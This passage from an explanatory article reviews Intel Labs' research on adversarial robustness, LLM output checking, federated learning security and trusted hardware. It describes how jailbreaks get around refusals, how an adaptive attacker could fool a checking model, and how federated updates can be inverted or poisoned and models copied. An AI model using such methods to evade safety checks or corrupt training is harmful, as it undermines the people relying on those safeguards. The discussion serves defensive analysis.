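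They applied the changes to ResNet-50 one after another, using a fast form of adversarial training. Accuracy under a ten-step attack with ε = 4/255 rose from 30.6 to 39.7 percent. The new proportions added 3.3 points, the overlapping windows 1.0, squeeze and excitation 1.5, and the smooth activation 3.2.

For the final tests, the team used full adversarial training and AutoAttack, a standard set of one black-box and three white-box attacks. With the same ε, the larger ResNet-101's accuracy under attack rose from 39.78 to 46.26 percent, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 67.1 to 71.9 percent. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gains were mostly 1 to 3 points. They appeared with several training methods, including one called MART, which is unrelated to Intel's toolkit of the same name.

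At a score of 46 percent, the attacks still succeed on more than half the pictures. The score also applies only to small changes. Under a related attack, the improved ResNet-101 scored 49.3 percent with ε at 4/255 and 23.0 percent at 8/255. The SHIELD tests used 16/255, so these numbers can't be used to compare the two defenses.

### How far adversarial training has come

Other researchers have since scored well above 46 percent on the same test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and found a best ImageNet score of 62.1 percent. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0 percent, using a network with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images from the web. The improved ResNet-101 has 46 million parameters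 and was trained on about 1.3 million images. Scale seems to have added far more robustness than design did, though the billion-parameter network was also a transformer, a family of networks that the three principles don't cover.

Even these scores depend on how well the attack fits the defense. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a model that combines an adversarially trained network with an add-on called MeanSparse. It scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack but 73.10 percent under an attack adapted to the add-on. The same network scores 73.71 percent without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain disappeared. The ImageNet model with 62.1 percent also uses MeanSparse, so its true robustness may be a little lower too.

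Making a model robust also still lowers its ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with conventionally trained networks of the same design and found the robust models 8.5 points less accurate on average on unaltered pictures. Because this loss occurs whether or not anyone attacks, a conventionally trained network may be the better choice for a system that rarely faces attackers.

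Robust networks share some of people's judgments about pictures, but they still make mistakes that people don't. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 artificial images, each designed to make two robust networks give different answers. They asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks involved agreed with people about half the time, but the average for each pair had to be 50 percent because people always had to side with one network or the other. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

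### Changes of color and angle

Adversarial training with a small ε also does not cover changes in color or angle. Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues (2024) tested such changes on WinCLIP in *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation*, which the GARD program helped fund. WinCLIP uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to mark defects in photographs of manufactured objects without training on those objects. For each photograph, the researchers searched for the rotation, hue and color saturation that hurt WinCLIP most, within limits that kept the defect clearly visible to people.

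They measured, roughly, the chance that WinCLIP scores a defective pixel higher than a normal one, so guessing would get 50 percent. With the best of three versions of CLIP, the figure fell from 80.1 to 59.8 percent on one set of products and from 76.4 to 40.3 percent, worse than guessing, on another. A stricter measure of how well the method outlines each defect fell from 64.2 to 23.6 percent and from 55.4 to 16.0 percent on the same two sets.

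A factory would rarely meet the worst combination for every item, so these figures are lower limits rather than forecasts. But the first measure still varied by up to 10 percent for some objects when the researchers rotated all the photographs by the same angle, and by up to 15 percent when they shifted all the hues equally. A version of CLIP with adversarial training lost less, mainly because it started lower, at 37.7 percent on the first set of products.

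### Checking a language model's answers

Members of the same partnership later moved from pictures to text. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the prompt unchanged and checking the answer. A second model, which can be another copy of the first, classifies the finished answer as harmful or harmless, so the system can withhold a harmful answer before the user sees it. This method requires no retraining and doesn't need to recognize every possible trick in the prompt.

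The researchers tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, collecting 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each. Each model then checked its own answers and the other's. The order of the checking prompt greatly affected the results. When the question about harm came before the answer, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42 percent of its own harmless answers and 80 percent of GPT-3.5's. One of the wrongly flagged answers gave instructions for opening a spreadsheet. The table gives the results with the question placed after the answer.

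| Checking model | Source of the answers | Harmful answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

Phute and colleagues concluded that the check reduced the success rate of attacks to "virtually 0". With 50 harmful answers per model, 98 percent means that the check missed one, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about one in ten. The researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which probably made the task easier than it would be with borderline answers. Both models are now years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

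The more serious gap is one SHIELD also had in 2018. The attacks in this test targeted only the model that wrote the answers, not the one that checked them. An adaptive attacker would have to get an answer that is useful for doing harm but that the checking model passes as harmless. That is harder than fooling one model, but the checking model is also a language model, and the attacker has some influence over the text it reads. The 98 to 100 percent result therefore measures how well the check works against attackers who don't know about it.

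Cornelius and colleagues reported that Intel Labs has since used LLMart to test the input and output guardrails for Enterprise RAG, an Intel product that connects language models to a company's own documents. They did not publish any scores.

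## Protecting models and training data from theft and tampering

The attacks described so far change a model's input. Others target the model itself or its training data. A defender may want to keep the model's weights secret, keep the training data private, and prove that a developer trained the model as claimed. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. A hospital may be willing to publish a model but not its patients' scans, and a company can keep its weights secret without being able to show what data went into them. The Intel team worked mainly on keeping training data private, through federated learning, and used hardware to help with the other two aims.

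### A round of federated learning in OpenFL

According to *OpenFL* (Reina, Gruzdev and colleagues, 2021), Intel's federated learning software of the same name began in Intel Labs' Security and Privacy Research lab as part of a project with the University of Pennsylvania. Jason Martin is listed 11th of 18 authors on that paper and ninth of 12 on the later journal article, also cited as *OpenFL* (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, 2022), so he was probably a contributor to the software rather than its main developer.

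Before training starts, every participant receives the model's code and a plan, which is a text file that sets the number of rounds, the tasks in each round and the method for combining the results. Because everyone agrees to the plan in advance, each hospital's security staff can read all the code that will run on their machines. The computers that hold the data, called collaborators, all connect to one central computer, the aggregator.

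In each round, a collaborator and the aggregator prove their identities to each other, and the collaborator asks for its next task over an encrypted connection. The aggregator can assign only tasks listed in the plan, not arbitrary commands. The collaborator downloads the current weights, tests them on its own data, trains the model further, and sends back the new weights with its test scores and its number of cases. The aggregator then combines the weights from all the collaborators. Foley and colleagues list as a limitation that one slow hospital can hold up everyone else.

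The usual way to combine the weights is a weighted average, which Ta, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Discrete Denoising Diffusion Model for Molecular Generation with OpenFL*, write as

w_new = Σₖ αₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the value from hospital k, and αₖ is normally that hospital's share of the training cases. Suppose hospital A has 300 patients, hospital B has 100, and one of the model's weights starts at 0.20. After local training, A sends back 0.24 and B sends back 0.40. The new value is 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.28, which is closer to A's value because A has more patients. The aggregator does the same for every other weight.

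### What trusted hardware adds

Federated learning keeps patient records at each hospital, but every hospital gets a full copy of the model, which it could steal, and whoever runs the aggregator can read every hospital's update. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent both by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which came from the same research lab as OpenFL, isolates a single program, while Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine.

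Reina and colleagues wanted three properties from a TEE. Whom each one protects depends on where the TEE is running.

| Property | In a hospital's computer | In the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: outsiders can't read the memory | Protects the model's owner from a hospital that wants to copy it | Protects the hospitals from an operator who wants to read their updates |
| Integrity: outsiders can't alter the running code | Protects the owner and the other hospitals from altered training | Protects everyone from altered averaging |
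| Attestation: a signed proof of which code started, on which hardware | Lets the owner check the machine before sending the model | Lets a hospital check the machine before sending an update |

Ordinary programs usually need extensive changes to run inside SGX. OpenFL avoids these changes by using Gramine, an open-source layer that supplies the operating system functions a program expects.

### The brain tumor studies

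The team tested federated learning on brain scans, first in a small feasibility study in 2018 and then more thoroughly in *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020). Martin is fourth of its 11 authors, and Weilin Xu, who later worked on the team's simulator attacks, is eighth. In the 2020 study, the model had to mark the tumor tissue in each scan. The team regrouped a public collection of scans from 210 patients by the ten hospitals that had supplied them. One hospital had 88 patients, and the others had between 4 and 34.

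The researchers scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the model and the experts both marked, divided by the sum of the two marked areas. If each marks 100 pixels and 86 coincide, the score is 0.86. The researchers tested the models on other patients from the public collection and on patients from two outside hospitals.

| Training data | Public collection | Washington University | MD Anderson |
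|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital (average of ten) | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| The largest hospital alone | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| All ten, federated | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| All ten, pooled in one place | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 |

Federated training came within about 0.01 of pooled training on all three tests, though it took 2.26 times as many passes through the data. On the public collection, its gain over training at a single hospital was 0.126 for the average hospital but only 0.032 for the largest. The federation was simulated, since the scans were already public and in one collection.

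Two years later, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reported on a real federation, with data from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, at 71 sites on six continents. Martin is second to last of its many authors. The researchers started with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 of the sites. Another 49 sites then trained it further through an aggregator at the University of Pennsylvania, and the last six sites supplied 590 cases for testing only. Training stopped after 73 rounds, with no meaningful change since round 42.

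Intel Labs summarizes the result as a 33 percent improvement in brain tumor detection, which is misleading because the model's job was to outline tumors in patients already known to have them. The figure compares how well the final and starting models outlined the tumor core, the part that matters most to surgeons, on held-back cases from the participating sites. The starting model's Dice score on those cases was 0.62, so a 33 percent gain would bring it to about 0.82. The gain was 27 percent at the six sites that took no part in training. For the whole tumor, Pati and colleagues give a gain of 23 percent in their summary but 16 percent in their results.

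The sites couldn't pool their data, so the study had no pooled version to compare with. The 33 percent therefore measures the benefit of having far more data, which federated learning made possible, and not how federated training compares with pooled training on the same cases. The benefit of more data also leveled off. On a set of outside cases, an intermediate model based on 2,471 cases did about as well as the final one, as did a combination of four models that the largest sites had each trained separately.

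Neither study tested the system's security against attacks. Pati and colleagues ran the aggregator inside SGX, showing that this was practical in a real federation. But they described their sites as trusting one another and published the finished model, so they did not need to keep its weights secret from the hospitals.

A site with 46 cases accidentally supplied wrongly marked scans, and the researchers discovered this only after training had ended. The errors did not noticeably harm the shared model, probably because the site was so small. But deliberate errors could also go unnoticed for that long, especially if the attacker takes care to hide them.

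### What updates reveal and what they can corrupt

A model update can reveal the data used to compute it. If a linear model trains for one step on one patient's scan, each weight changes in proportion to the matching number in the scan, so the update is a scaled copy of the scan. Training on many patients for many steps obscures the individual scans, but Sheller and colleagues warned that attackers may still be able to approximate training data from a model's weights. A dishonest participant can also tamper with training so that the model memorizes more about other participants' patients.

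Hiding the updates inside a TEE doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average still goes back to everyone. In the two-hospital example, A knows the new value is 0.28 and that its own contribution was 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18. The remaining 0.10 is a quarter of B's value, so B must have sent 0.40. With 49 hospitals, A could work out only the combined contribution of the other 48, which reveals much less about any one of them. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise during training. This limits what anyone can learn about a single patient from the updates or the finished model, but it can make the model less accurate.

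The average is also easy to corrupt. If B wants the new value to be 1.00 and can guess what A will send, it can send 3.28, since 0.18 + 0.25 × 3.28 = 1.00. A check for extreme values would catch that, so a careful attacker would make smaller changes over many rounds. B could also claim to have 900 patients instead of 100, which would raise its share of the average from 25 to 75 percent. Attestation would show that B ran the agreed code, but not that its scans and labels were genuine.

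### Copying a model through its answers

Hiding the weights also doesn't stop someone from copying a model by using it. In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy on them. If the model is linear and returns exact scores, the attacker doesn't need to train a copy. For a model with 1,000 weights and one constant, an input of all zeros reveals the constant, and 1,000 more inputs, each with a single 1 and the rest zeros, reveal the weights one at a time. Large neural networks are much harder to recover exactly, but an attacker usually needs only a copy that behaves similarly.

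A TEE can't prevent this copying, because the owner intends the model's answers to leave it. The owner can limit the number of queries or return a label instead of exact scores, which slows copying but also makes the service less useful. An attacker who only wants to fool the model may not need a close copy, as the team's attack on SHIELD with substitute networks had already shown.

### The 2025 attacks on SGX and TDX

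In the fall of 2025, three attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server and cheap equipment could defeat the TEE itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap, which cost about $1,000, mainly broke confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM, put the cost of its hardware at under 50 euros. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the threat to newer servers, TDX, and the equivalent protections from AMD and Nvidia. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

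The TEE.fail researchers also extracted attestation-signing keys from machines that counted as fully up to date. This matters more than reading one machine's memory, because an attacker with such a key can forge the proof that a program is running inside a genuine TEE. A hospital or model owner elsewhere would then send its secrets to an unprotected machine.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of what its TEEs protect against. This threat model is clear, but it fits federated learning badly. A model's owner wants protection from the hospital, which has the computer in its own building, and the hospitals want protection from whoever runs the aggregator, who also has the computer on site. The people the TEE is supposed to keep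 out often have the easiest physical access. TEEs still help against remote intruders, and against insiders who would copy a file but not tamper with a server's hardware.

In March 2026, a researcher said he had extracted a key used to protect SGX on Intel's Gemini Lake chips. This separate claim was less serious for this kind of work. Intel (2026) replied that the problem affected only that family of Pentium and Celeron processors, relied on flaws the company had already addressed, and did not affect TDX.

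### Recording where a model came from

Intel Labs' later work turned to the third aim, proving how a model was made. Many companies hire outsiders to train their models or download finished ones, and then can't tell whether someone has tampered with them. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller's *Building Trust in AI* cites research in which changing 0.01 percent of a popular training dataset, or 100 images in every million, was enough to make a model misclassify images.

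Their system records a model's lineage, its history from the original data to the finished product. At each step, software hashes the data, code and settings, producing short digital fingerprints that change if anything in the files changes. It signs these fingerprints and writes them to a public-style log that nobody can edit without detection. The next step starts only if its inputs match the recorded fingerprints. TDX protects the measurements and the signing keys. Anyone who later checks the model can trace it back through every step.

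In an early prototype, all this added 6 to 8 percent to the running time, depending on the training job and the data. That seems acceptable for a company that needs the evidence. Spoczynski and colleagues reported no test against an attacker.

Spoczynski and colleagues expect the system to make poisoning much harder because it would flag unauthorized changes. That should hold for changes made after the first fingerprint. If a supplier poisons the data and then signs it, every later check will pass, and the record will show only who supplied it. The system also relies on TDX, so a forged attestation could add a false step to the chain. Companies often change one component without repeating the whole process, and the researchers list preserving the guarantees in such cases as a practical challenge.

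### OpenFL in 2026

Intel originally hosted OpenFL on its GitHub account. By January 2025, Ta and colleagues, from Intel and the drug company AbbVie, were directing users to a separate account named securefederatedai. OpenFL has lasted longer than MART, the team's attack toolkit, which is now archived. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, September 2026) compared 14 frameworks and marked those with fewer than ten code changes in two years as abandoned. OpenFL was not marked as abandoned, but the threshold is low and doesn't show how much of the work Intel still does.

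Süwer and colleagues judged the frameworks on five requirements for medical research. OpenFL failed one because it has no built-in way to convert different hospitals' data into a common format. Eight of the other 13 frameworks failed it too. This matters in practice because the 2022 tumor study had to supply its sites with separate software for preparing scans.

OpenFL only partly met the other four requirements: security and auditing, reusable versions of the training process, finding suitable patients before training, and tracing results. Seven of the other frameworks fully met the security requirement. OpenFL has technical safeguards such as encryption, but hospitals must select and load their data by hand, which Süwer and colleagues did not count as proper control over what hospitals disclose. The final model is also downloaded as a file with no link to the plan that produced it, so a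 hospital that receives the file later can't tell from it how the model was trained. Süwer and colleagues built a rival framework, FL-Net, and wrote the requirements that only FL-Net fully met, so the overall scores deserve some caution. The missing link between model and plan is a more specific criticism, and Intel Labs designed its lineage system to close this kind of gap.
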